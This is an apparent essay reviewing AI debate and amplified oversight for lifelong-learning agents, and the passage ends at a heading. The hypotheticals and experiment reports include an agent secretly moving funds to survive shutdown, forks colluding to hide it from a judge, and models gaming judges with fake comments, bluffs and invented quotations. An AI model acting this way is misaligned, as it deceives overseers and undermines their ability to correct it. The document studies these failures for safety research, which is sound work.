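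The proof lets Bob consult Alice's strategy as often as he needs to, which suggests using a fork of the same agent. But it also assumes that Alice's strategy stays fixed while he works out his response, and a lifelong learner's strategy would keep changing. The proof shows that a good Bob exists but doesn't give developers a way to train one. Its bound on his computation is multiplied by 8 for every subclaim in a round, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion.

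### How much checking a robust argument needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob first checks whether the argument is too sensitive to mistakes, and if it is, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring the more important ones, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. The judge checks the last subclaim picked.

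In the drug example, if the drug doesn't really work, at least 17 of the 66 studies that Alice cites must be unsound or fail to support her, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of those. Over d rounds, he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three rounds and ρ = 4, that minimum is one in 64. Repeating the debate about 300 times would give him a 99 per cent chance of catching the lie, whereas checking the whole tree would mean looking at 970,299 claims.

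Bob needs to understand only the structure of the argument. He doesn't have to know which subclaims are false or share any of Alice's experience. This is an advantage with a lifelong learner, because the opponent could be a much simpler system with no hidden history of its own. The guarantee also holds for each question rather than on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does.

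However, Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can ask people questions but can't use any knowledge of how they decide. If even the best way of breaking down a claim has sensitivity ρ in each of d rounds, the number of human judgements must grow in proportion to ρᵈ. The obfuscated argument with 1,024 steps has ρ = 2 in each of ten rounds, so a judge would have to check roughly 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, as many as the argument contains. In this setting, the theorem confirms what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020.

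The result leaves open whether experts' knowledge usually has robust arguments behind it. A doctor's diagnosis may rest on many separate signs, any one of which could be misleading without changing the conclusion, while a chess combination usually depends on every move. Nobody seems to have measured how often experts' judgements are robust in this way, and for an agent that learns throughout its life, this may matter more than any further improvement to the protocol.

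### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

Most theoretical work on debate assumes that AI systems know more than people because they can compute more. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that an AI's advantage is more likely to come from facts about the world that people haven't learned. Their account fits a lifelong learner much better. They also drop the assumption that the debaters know in advance how the judge will decide. In their model, the debaters answer a series of questions, see only the judge's verdicts, and must work out from them which answers are true.

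An opponent that doesn't challenge wrong answers can ruin this process. In one example from Lechner and colleagues, the same question comes up repeatedly. There are two possible answers and two arguments, only one of which is decisive. If the first debater uses the other argument, the judge accepts whatever the opponent says. Suppose the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and the opponent agrees. The judge then accepts the answer. Because the first debater has won, it has no reason to change and gives the same wrong answer every time. Lechner and colleagues show that this can happen when developers reward the opponent as usual, by wins and losses. They recommend measuring regret instead, so that the opponent is penalized for losing only when it could have won.

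Even then, opposed debaters can get half of all the questions wrong in another constructed example, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers consider training debaters to cooperate.

This suggestion has a weakness when the agent's motives are uncertain. The cooperating debaters share the aim of finding the true answer, but the judge never tells them that answer, so developers can't directly reward them for finding it. Debate uses two opponents because developers don't want to rely on either one being honest.

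Mistakes by the judge are a further problem. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each question, 100 wrong labels lead to roughly 100 extra mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues prove that wrong verdicts can do much more damage in debate. If the debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. If d is 10, 100 wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 1,000 mistakes.

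Tacit knowledge makes wrong verdicts more likely. A judge who can't recognise good research taste will sometimes reject a sound plan because the agent can't defend it, and accept a worse one that comes with a tidy argument. These errors will be most common where the agent has the most knowledge it can't explain, and each one will teach the agent something false about what people want.

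## A six-month start-up project judged by an overseer who was not there

An agent that has run one project for months knows things about it that nobody else knows, so its overseer can't consult other experts the way someone judging a chess master can consult other chess masters. Byrnes discusses this case in *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), where he argues that AI systems will be little help in overseeing brain-like AGI.

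His target is "amplified oversight", the plan to have weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger, untrusted ones. Iterated amplification fits this description well, but debate fits less well because neither debater has to be trustworthy.

Byrnes numbers the systems by ability. A level-7 agent has spent six months working out the strategy and organisation of a new company, and a slightly weaker level-6 agent has to supervise it. Supporters of the plan hope that level 6 can do whatever level 7 can if it has a big team and more time. The inefficiency would be acceptable if level 6 had to check only 0.1 per cent of level 7's decisions.

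### Finding an overseer to trust

Byrnes doubts that the plan can start. He considers language models "basically fine", but when he wrote, he thought they weren't competent enough as overseers to make a big difference. He also doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy.

The difference comes from how the two kinds of system learn. A language model learns to predict what people write and then writes similar things, so it picks up much of people's ordinary decency. Byrnes argues that a brain-like agent would not. If it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing gets people ice cream, but it won't want to queue unless it already wants ice cream. Its wants come from its reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that makes an agent care about people. A weaker agent of the same design would have the same fault.

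His doubts about the competence of language models look less justified now. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (reported by Aaronson), so language models may be more useful overseers than he expected. But he also argues that they become less trustworthy as developers rely more on rewarding success at tasks and less on imitation of human text. If he is right, some of the training that made them more competent also made them less trustworthy. He cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than the previous generation.

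### An overseer that learns on the job

Suppose developers did have a level-6 agent they trusted. To judge level 7's plans, it would have to understand the options and concepts level 7 had come up with. Byrnes expects level 7's motives to shift as it acquires these concepts, and he calls the task of supervision "inherently corrupting" because he sees the same danger for level 6 when it learns them.

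For example, the start-up agent might begin by wanting satisfied customers. After months of studying sales data, it might think mainly about a score that predicts whether a customer will renew, and start raising that score by making cancellation difficult. An overseer has to understand the score to assess the sales plan, and may come to care about the score too.

The argument shows how an overseer could lose its good motives, but not how quickly. Developers could also restore a saved copy of level 6 after every check, so that nothing it learned carried over. But that copy would have to relearn the company's history each time, which makes Byrnes's remaining objection harder to answer.

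### The price of catching up

Byrnes's remaining objection is that nobody can judge one of the agent's decisions on its own, because each builds on everything the agent has learned about the company. He concludes that checking 0.1 per cent of the decisions is hardly easier than checking all of them by redoing the project.

Suppose the agent worked for 1,000 hours and made 10,000 decisions, one every six minutes. An overseer that already knew the history could check ten of them in an hour. But suppose it first has to redo the work that led up to each one. If the ten decisions are picked at random, the last comes on average 10/11 of the way through the project. Working through the history in order, the overseer would spend about 909 hours catching up and one hour checking, only 9 per cent less time than the 1,000 hours needed to redo the whole project. If it redid the whole project and also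 spent six minutes checking each of the 10,000 decisions, the full check would take 2,000 hours, and checking only the sample would save a little over half of that time.

More generally, the average time for k checks is

time = k × t + c × H × k / (k + 1)

where t is the time per check, H is the length of the project, and c is the time it takes to catch up on one hour of history.

| Overseer | Time for ten checks |
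|---|---|
| Already knows the history | 1 hour |
| Redoes the project up to the last decision checked (c = 1) | 910 hours |
| Catches up from good records (c = 0.05) | 46 hours |
| Starts from a fresh copy for each check (c = 1) | 5,001 hours |

The argument therefore depends on c, which nobody seems to have measured for a long project run by an AI agent. Byrnes's conclusion follows if c is close to 1. It could be higher, because level 6 works more slowly than level 7. It could also be much lower, since a new chief executive can take over a company without reliving its history, although she usually has colleagues who remember it.

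Byrnes argues more fully for a high c in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, which criticises the idea, also proposed by Ought, of training an agent by auditing its individual steps. For example, an agent designing an aeroplane might suggest emailing a bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be a great idea, but the auditor can't tell without knowing a lot about metallurgy, aerospace engineering and this particular design.

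The agent in that essay cares only about how its next step would look in an audit. The auditor must therefore be able to distinguish the one proposal that advances the project from 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar ones that don't. If she wrongly approves one in every 1,000 useless proposals, she would approve about 1,000 out of a million, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the useful proposal to those. If the start-up agent wants the company to succeed, its overseer only has to catch serious faults, which is easier.

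Even perfect checks miss faults in decisions nobody samples. If one of the 10,000 decisions is disastrous, ten random checks have a one in 1,000 chance of including it. Spot checks are better at finding mistakes the agent makes often.

### A fork at month six

An obvious way to avoid catching up is to copy the agent. A copy made at month six has the whole history of the company in its weights, so its c is zero. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes imagines a busy AGI making a team of copies, one of which hires employees while another picks a plot of land. A copy could just as well spend an hour arguing against the original's plans.

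A fork would also be a fairer opponent than a level-6 agent. Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is much stronger, it may be able to tell lies the other can't refute. They suggest letting each debater see the other's activations from earlier turns, which should make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Forks seem well suited to this because they start with the same internal representations.

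Debate also works better than amplification when no assistant can be trusted. Suppose a person using amplification asks one copy of the agent whether a software contract is safe to sign, and the copy conceals a clause that would give the agent control of the company's servers. The person uses this answer in her own, and the next model learns from the result. No other copy has any reason to object, so amplification needs assistants that are trying to help.

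In a debate, Alice might defend the contract for the same bad reason. Bob will point out the clause if he knows about it and wants to win, even if he doesn't care about the company's owners. Debate therefore doesn't need to start with an honest agent, provided the debaters care enough about the verdict and the judge can recognise a good objection.

The judge also has to stay trustworthy, so corruption is still a danger. But she only needs to learn the concepts that come up in the debates, which is much less work than following the whole project.

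### What the judge can't look up

The fork gives Bob the agent's history, but the judge still lacks it. Good records would help a great deal. Irving and colleagues built a prototype game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see the photograph. Each player may reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so the judge can believe her if he doesn't. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie successfully.

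A complete log of the company's emails and accounts could serve the same purpose as the photograph, as long as the agent couldn't alter it. Suppose Alice says that a supplier made all 24 of its deliveries on time. Bob remembers that the ninth was late and shows the judge that entry, which is the only one she has to read. If she spends an hour on each debate, ten checks take ten hours, compared with 910 for the overseer that had to redo the work.

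This won't work for events that left no record. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. If the supplier's manager sounded evasive in an unrecorded phone call, both forks remember it, but Alice can deny it.

Much of what the agent has learned won't be about single events. It may have a sense of what customers will put up with, built up over thousands of small exchanges. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a similar difficulty in their debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019. They tried a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the spring toys, but videos showed only what happened, and nobody on the team could easily explain why. They did not expect debate to work when a debater could say only that she had evidence from observation. A good deal of business judgement rests on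 evidence of this kind.

Saved copies of the agent could fill some of the gaps. Under the cross-examination rule of Barnes and colleagues, a debater could question a saved copy of her opponent perhaps ten times and show the judge whichever answer she liked. In theory, cross-examination lets a judge settle any problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

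Developers could extend the rule to the whole project by saving a copy of the agent every month. Bob could then ask the copy from month two, saved long before anyone proposed the contract, what it thought of the supplier's manager. That copy doesn't know about the later dispute, so it can't adapt its memories to suit either side. But its answer would be unreliable if the agent already had something to hide in month two.

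### Two forks that want the same thing

A fork's greatest weakness as an opponent is that it starts with the original's motives. Debate relies on a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but worried that they could then collude by telling lies that fit together. Rewarding only the winner prevents this if the debaters want only to win. But a brain-like agent would come to the debate with desires it had acquired over its lifetime.

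Suppose the start-up agent has moved some of the company's money into an account that the owners don't know about, so that it can keep running if they try to shut it down. Both forks know about the account and want to protect it. Each values winning the debate at 1, losing at −1, and the loss of the account at −10. Bob is about to lose, and he could win by revealing the account:

reveal: 1 − 10 = −9

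keep quiet: −1

He keeps quiet, and the judge sees a lively argument about something else. He would speak up only if winning were worth more than 5 to him and losing were correspondingly worse. The forks can reach this arrangement without communicating, because each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself.

Developers could try to make the agent care more about verdicts by changing how they affect its reward. Or they could look for an opponent with different motives. For example, they could copy the agent before the project began and reward the copy for finding faults as it observed all six months. This would take another 1,000 hours of computing, as much as redoing the project, but developers might accept twice the computing bill for an important project. Byrnes's cost argument is much weaker if an overseer can learn the history as it happens.

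The observer would learn by watching rather than by making the decisions, so it might miss some of the original's tacit knowledge. It would also pick up the original's new concepts, which is how Byrnes expects supervision to corrupt an overseer. And he doubts anyone knows how to write a reward function that would give the observer the intended motives.

### Keeping or discarding what the forks learn

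Forks start to diverge as soon as they separate. After a one-hour debate, developers can delete both forks and let the original continue, losing little. If they keep an opponent for a month, it will have missed that month at the company, so they must either bring it up to date or replace it with a new fork.

Sometimes they will want to keep what a fork has learned. While preparing for a debate, Bob may have studied employment law and found that the company's contracts are invalid. He could leave a report, but it would omit whatever he couldn't put into words. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes lists "merging weight-updates from clones" among the advantages of AGI, but doesn't explain how to do it.

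Researchers have studied merging in ordinary neural networks. The usual method starts from a shared base with weights θ and calculates how far training moved each copy from it. If those changes are τ_A and τ_B, the merged model is

θ_merged = θ + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

With λ = 1 this adds the changes, and with λ = ½ it averages the two copies. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which merging versions of a model with a shared training history lost almost no performance. Models with different origins first need their neurons matched up. Forks share their history up to the moment of copying, so they start out well suited to merging.

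They don't necessarily stay in one. *Model Merging* (2026) gives a mathematical reason, which a single weight can illustrate. The weight starts at 0. Fork A's task would work best with a weight of 10, and fork B's with 6. Suppose each update moves the weight a tenth of the way to its target. After one update, A's weight is 1.0 and B's is 0.6. Adding the two changes gives 1.6, the same as one update on both tasks together.

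After two updates, the sum is 3.04 while joint training gives 2.88, because each fork's second update doesn't account for the other's first. If both forks train until they reach their targets, the sum is 16, twice the best compromise of 8. The average is also 8 here, but it wouldn't match the best compromise if one task were more sensitive to the weight than the other.

*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found a similar pattern in experiments on vision and language models trained for between 2 and 2,048 steps before merging. Longer training eventually reduced the merged models' performance by more than 2.4 per cent with every method except simple averaging, whose accuracy levelled off at 65.2 per cent after 1,024 steps. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) describes one explanation, that overtrained models memorise difficult examples and merging then loses them.

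The effect is sometimes small. In *CABS+* (2026), merged accuracy was 80.11 per cent after one pass through the models' training data and 80.45 per cent after ten, with higher accuracy in between.

*Will it Merge?* (2026) reports a more discouraging finding for a lifelong learner. The experiment trained a separate expert on each example, confirmed that it had learned the example, and tested whether the knowledge survived merging. The best predictor of survival was how well the base model had already done on the material. If the same holds for forks, Bob's improvements to skills the original already had would merge well, while his new knowledge of employment law would be the most likely to disappear.

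All of this research used models fine-tuned on particular tasks, and nobody knows whether the results would carry over to agents that had spent months apart. For debaters, deleting the forks may be better than merging them, because a merger could bring back whatever they had learned about persuading the judge, along with anything useful.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questions how sharp the break between language models and brain-like agents will be. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes said he was baffled that Greenblatt described the change from MuZero to language models as continuous. Greenblatt replied that developers could move between the two in gradual steps, such as using a language model as one component of a MuZero-like agent. He agreed that the two can be very different for alignment, but he expects many or most of the techniques he thinks about to work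 for both.

One of his examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers determine its reward. Another was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. The last was control, which means limiting the harm a system could do even if its motives were bad.

Byrnes had already argued in the same essay that human feedback would not transfer well. In a language model, feedback gently reinforces some of the behaviours already learned from text, and developers usually limit how much it can change the model. In a brain-like agent, reward would have to build all the behaviour from scratch, which takes much stronger optimisation and so tends to produce behaviour that exploits mistakes in the ratings. Control seems the most likely of the three to transfer, because it doesn't depend on the agent having good motives.

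The two also disagree about how much time there will be to test an overseer. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects a brain-like design to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in at most about two years, and possibly within a single training run. A level-6 agent might then exist only briefly before level 7 replaced it. Greenblatt replies that weaker versions of the new design will come first, and that developers will probably combine them with language models and imitation of human data. He estimates from AlphaGo Zero's progress that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman performance would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power, which he considers a substantial gap. He also notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range.

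Gradual progress would make it easier to find a trustworthy overseer, since each new agent would differ less from the one before. That overseer would still lack the history of a six-month project, but might catch up faster if the early agents still did much of their thinking in language and left readable notes. Developers could measure this by letting such an agent run a project for several weeks and planting a flaw in one of its decisions. They could then compare how long a newcomer and a fork of the agent took to find the flaw, and whether each could convince a judge who had seen none of the work.

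## Experiments that rewarded models and people for winning debates

In 2026, researchers trained capable language models on the verdicts of short debates, as Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Most experiments in between tested only whether a debate helps the judge, without training on the verdicts. Nobody has yet planted a flaw in a long project to see which overseer finds it.

### Training against a judge that never changes

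In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

In each debate, Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. If Alice gets six votes, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. One model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each, and learns from both.

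For comparison, the team trained the same starting model to play only Alice, with the judge reading her solution but no criticism of it. This is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They also trained the starting model on the correct answers, to estimate how well it could do with a perfect signal.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% |
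| Judge who also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the ordinary judge and the correct answers. The gain is only two percentage points, and the team acknowledges that its statistics overstate how certain the gain is, because it treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

When Alice trained alone, her reward kept rising after her accuracy peaked and began to fall, which researchers call reward hacking. When she trained against Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability matters more than the peak itself, because developers can't tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

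Kenton and colleagues tracked the hacking through the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge's decisions match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers it rejects. Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. Alice then learns to make her solutions sound more authoritative, and the judge accepts 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. Her reward rises from 75 to 96 per cent of the maximum although she is no better at mathematics, and the coefficient drops to 0.20.

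In the real experiment, Alice's methods were cruder. When she trained alone, she learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When she trained against Bob, her later solutions didn't contain these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

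The team also made the judge weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, a single criticism did less to keep Alice accurate, but letting her reply to Bob made up much of the difference. A reply had not helped with the normal judge.

In another test, Alice's prompt included an instruction to give wrong answers. She obeyed at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is mildly encouraging about training a lifelong learner with bad motives, but an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a desire an agent has built up over years. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild.

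### What Bob learned

Bob changed in less reassuring ways. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge he bluffed, made up quotations from Alice's solution and wrote in capital letters.

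In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer until he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The team then limited him to 50–150 words. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it. They also discuss a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which Alice's counterpart became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

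In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they can tolerate some of this because, after training, developers keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that he may argue a bad case, as long as Alice has to write solutions that stand up to it.

That works when a prompt can separate the roles. The model stores what it learned as Bob in the same weights as what it learned as Alice, but it answers a user's mathematics question as Alice. A lifelong learner would have one continuous history and no such prompt. It would probably remember how it won as Bob, and could use the same methods to get its owners to approve a plan.

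Bob's difficulty lay at least partly in convincing the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob using the correct answers and kept Alice fixed. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions well when rewarded for classifying them himself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right classification.

### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to study these effects in 2026. Its team generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 criticisms of each solution, and had a judge score every pair. They then calculated what would happen if each side submitted the best of several random draws. If there are N answers and an answer has rank r, with N the best, its chance of being the best of n draws is

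(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2 per cent chance of being picked in a single draw and an 18 per cent chance when the judge picks the best of ten draws. Increasing n, the number of draws, therefore reproduces some of training's tendency to favour solutions the judge prefers, without changing any weights.

Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 debate 28 questions about programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, and found that adding a critic usually led to more accurate solutions. Selecting the critic's best arguments made no measurable difference, which suggests that an untrained critic may be enough.

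Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, because in their preliminary runs a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The methods differ enough that both results could be right. Picking the best of ten solutions shows what works on one question, but not what a model learns across thousands, such as a phrase that impresses the judge every time. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation and says training the critic may become useful only under stronger pressure. An agent that learns for months would be under much stronger pressure, so the result from Kenton and colleagues, who used real training, seems the better guide.

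Both experiments used simple formats in which one side criticises the other. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built a version of prover-estimator debate, which is designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, and trained models on it with reinforcement learning. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### When a critic improves the verdict

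A verdict is useful as a reward only if the criticism makes it more accurate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, on 976 programming problems and on 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, without training any models. A stronger model wrote and defended an answer, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge heard only the defence.

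They scored the judge on correct and wrong answers separately and averaged the two scores, a measure called macro-F1. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves all 100. It is right 70 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 because it catches none of the wrong answers.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Judge checked the answer: consultancy | Judge checked the answer: debate |
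|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. In the first three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. The evidence about checking comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

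Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The first result also depends on the wording of the judge's prompt, and a simpler prompt reduced the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. A single independent criticism provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

If the rule holds, a fork of the start-up agent would easily meet its requirement that the critic know more than the judge. But the judge couldn't check a claim about what the customers will tolerate by working through it, as she could with a counterexample to a computer program. She might end up summarising the fork's testimony, as the judges in the last two pairs did.

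### People as judges

Irving and colleagues designed debate with human judges in mind. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges in experiments with 507 people and several language models. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one assigned to defend a true statement and the other a false one. They argued about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), in three turns of up to 100 words each.

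The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic. People picked the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent of the time afterwards. Among people who instead questioned a single consultant, who might be arguing for either statement, the rate went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

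Among the language models, results varied:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. The contrast in the title also partly reflects different starting points, because a judge who is right 85 per cent of the time has much less room to improve than one who is right 41 per cent of the time. When the researchers prompted models to hold mistaken beliefs, some did improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, but only from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. However, a model told to hold a belief may not revise it as a person would.

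A judge who is right 57.6 per cent of the time would reward honesty only weakly. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the honest side earns 0.576 − 0.424, or about 0.15 per debate on average. Over many debates, this would favour honesty if the judge's mistakes were random, but if the judge keeps making the same mistakes, a debater can learn which false claims succeed. Lechner and colleagues showed that debaters can also make many more mistakes than the judge.

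When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes in small groups and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate didn't raise it further. They also found that people who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, though only about a quarter of judgements were that confident. Developers could use only those judgements to reward models, but the models would then get no feedback on the harder questions.

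### The earlier pattern

In the 2023 experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues, which he describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, people debated questions about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not read. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations. Debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when GPT-4 debated. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models did help judges who couldn't see the story, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. The same year, a team led by Kenton tested debate on tasks, including mathematics and programming, where the judge could see everything. On these tasks, debate did little better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

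*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an experiment that went further by training the debaters, again on hidden stories. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with a version from earlier in training. Training consultants brought no such gain. But judges were almost as accurate as with the fully trained debaters, at 77 per cent, when they read arguments for both answers by models that had not seen each other's case. The judges seem to have benefited mainly from the information in the arguments rather than from the rebuttals.

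Debate therefore helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and helped little or not at all otherwise. This is most likely because debaters can find the relevant passage for a judge who can't see the story, and a judge who can read it needs their help less.

The 2026 results change this pattern but don't overturn it. Elasky and colleagues found clear gains even though the judge could see the whole problem, so debate can help without hidden information if the critic is better at finding mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that the main benefit appears during training, which most of the earlier experiments could not have detected. Carro and colleagues' result with people fits the older pattern better, because most people knew little about the topics.

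A lifelong learner would have both advantages over its judge: it would have years of private experience and would better understand what that experience means. Going by the earlier pattern, this should make it an ideal debater. But debaters in the story experiments could prove what the story said, while an agent can quote only the recorded parts of its experience.

### What debating does to people's beliefs

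People who compete in debating tournaments learn continuously throughout their lives, can't undo what they learn, and use the same brain to argue and to decide what is true. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 of these debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions.

Tournaments assign each speaker to a side at random. Speakers prepare for 15 minutes and debate for about an hour, and experienced adjudicators score them. The researchers surveyed the speakers before the tournament, just before each debate and just after it. Because the assignment is random, it must be the cause of any difference between the two sides' beliefs.

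In one round, speakers debated the motion that the house regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. They estimated the chance that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, where countries have abolished border checks. They also predicted how often their side would win in other rooms and divided money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion.

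The researchers paid for accurate estimates. A speaker who gave a statement a probability of r per cent won a prize with probability

1 − (R − r/100)²

where R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who says 70 per cent has a 91 per cent chance of the prize if the statement is true and a 51 per cent chance if it is false. Under this rule, speakers do best by reporting what they really believe.

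| Measure | Gap between sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help one's own side | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that one's own side will win in other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

The first two gaps before the debate are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged over the three measures, the effect is about a fifth of what laboratory studies had found. The gap in donations before the debate could be due to chance. But an hour of listening to the other side did not clearly reduce the differences, although speakers learned more of the other side's arguments. On the second day of the online tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80 per cent as large as it had been after the debate.

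Experience only partly reduced the effect. Veterans' factual beliefs shifted roughly half as much as those of less experienced speakers, but their confidence in the assigned side shifted just as much. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Adjudicators predicted that speakers would persuade themselves, so the bias persisted even though the debating community knew about it.

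Schwardmann and colleagues found one likely cause in how speakers prepare. On average, speakers thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and apparently didn't allow for having looked harder for arguments on their own side. This imbalance accounted for 44 per cent of the shift in confidence but only 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs. The study also found weak evidence that speakers received higher scores when their beliefs happened to match their side.

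The experiment shows that having to argue for a position is enough to change what people think is true, even when they know it was assigned at random. It doesn't show that winning debates distorts beliefs, because most of the shift had happened by the end of the 15 minutes of preparation, before anyone had won, and no comparison group prepared the same arguments without wanting to win.

Whether a brain-like agent would do the same depends on its design. In Byrnes's account, reward acts mainly on what the agent wants, so wanting to win would not directly make a claim seem true. But reward would influence which thoughts the agent pursued. If the agent spent a week looking for reasons to think a supplier was reliable, its world model would learn mostly from those reasons, and the agent might not correct for the reasons for doubt it never looked for.

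Letting debaters choose their own answers, as Irving and colleagues intended, would remove some of this pressure. An agent that already believed the supplier was reliable would at worst become overconfident. But Bob always has to argue against Alice, so an agent that regularly played Bob might come to distrust sound plans. Developers could avoid this by having a fork of the agent play Bob and deleting the fork afterwards, but then the agent would learn nothing from Bob's side of the debate.

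### Months under the same judge

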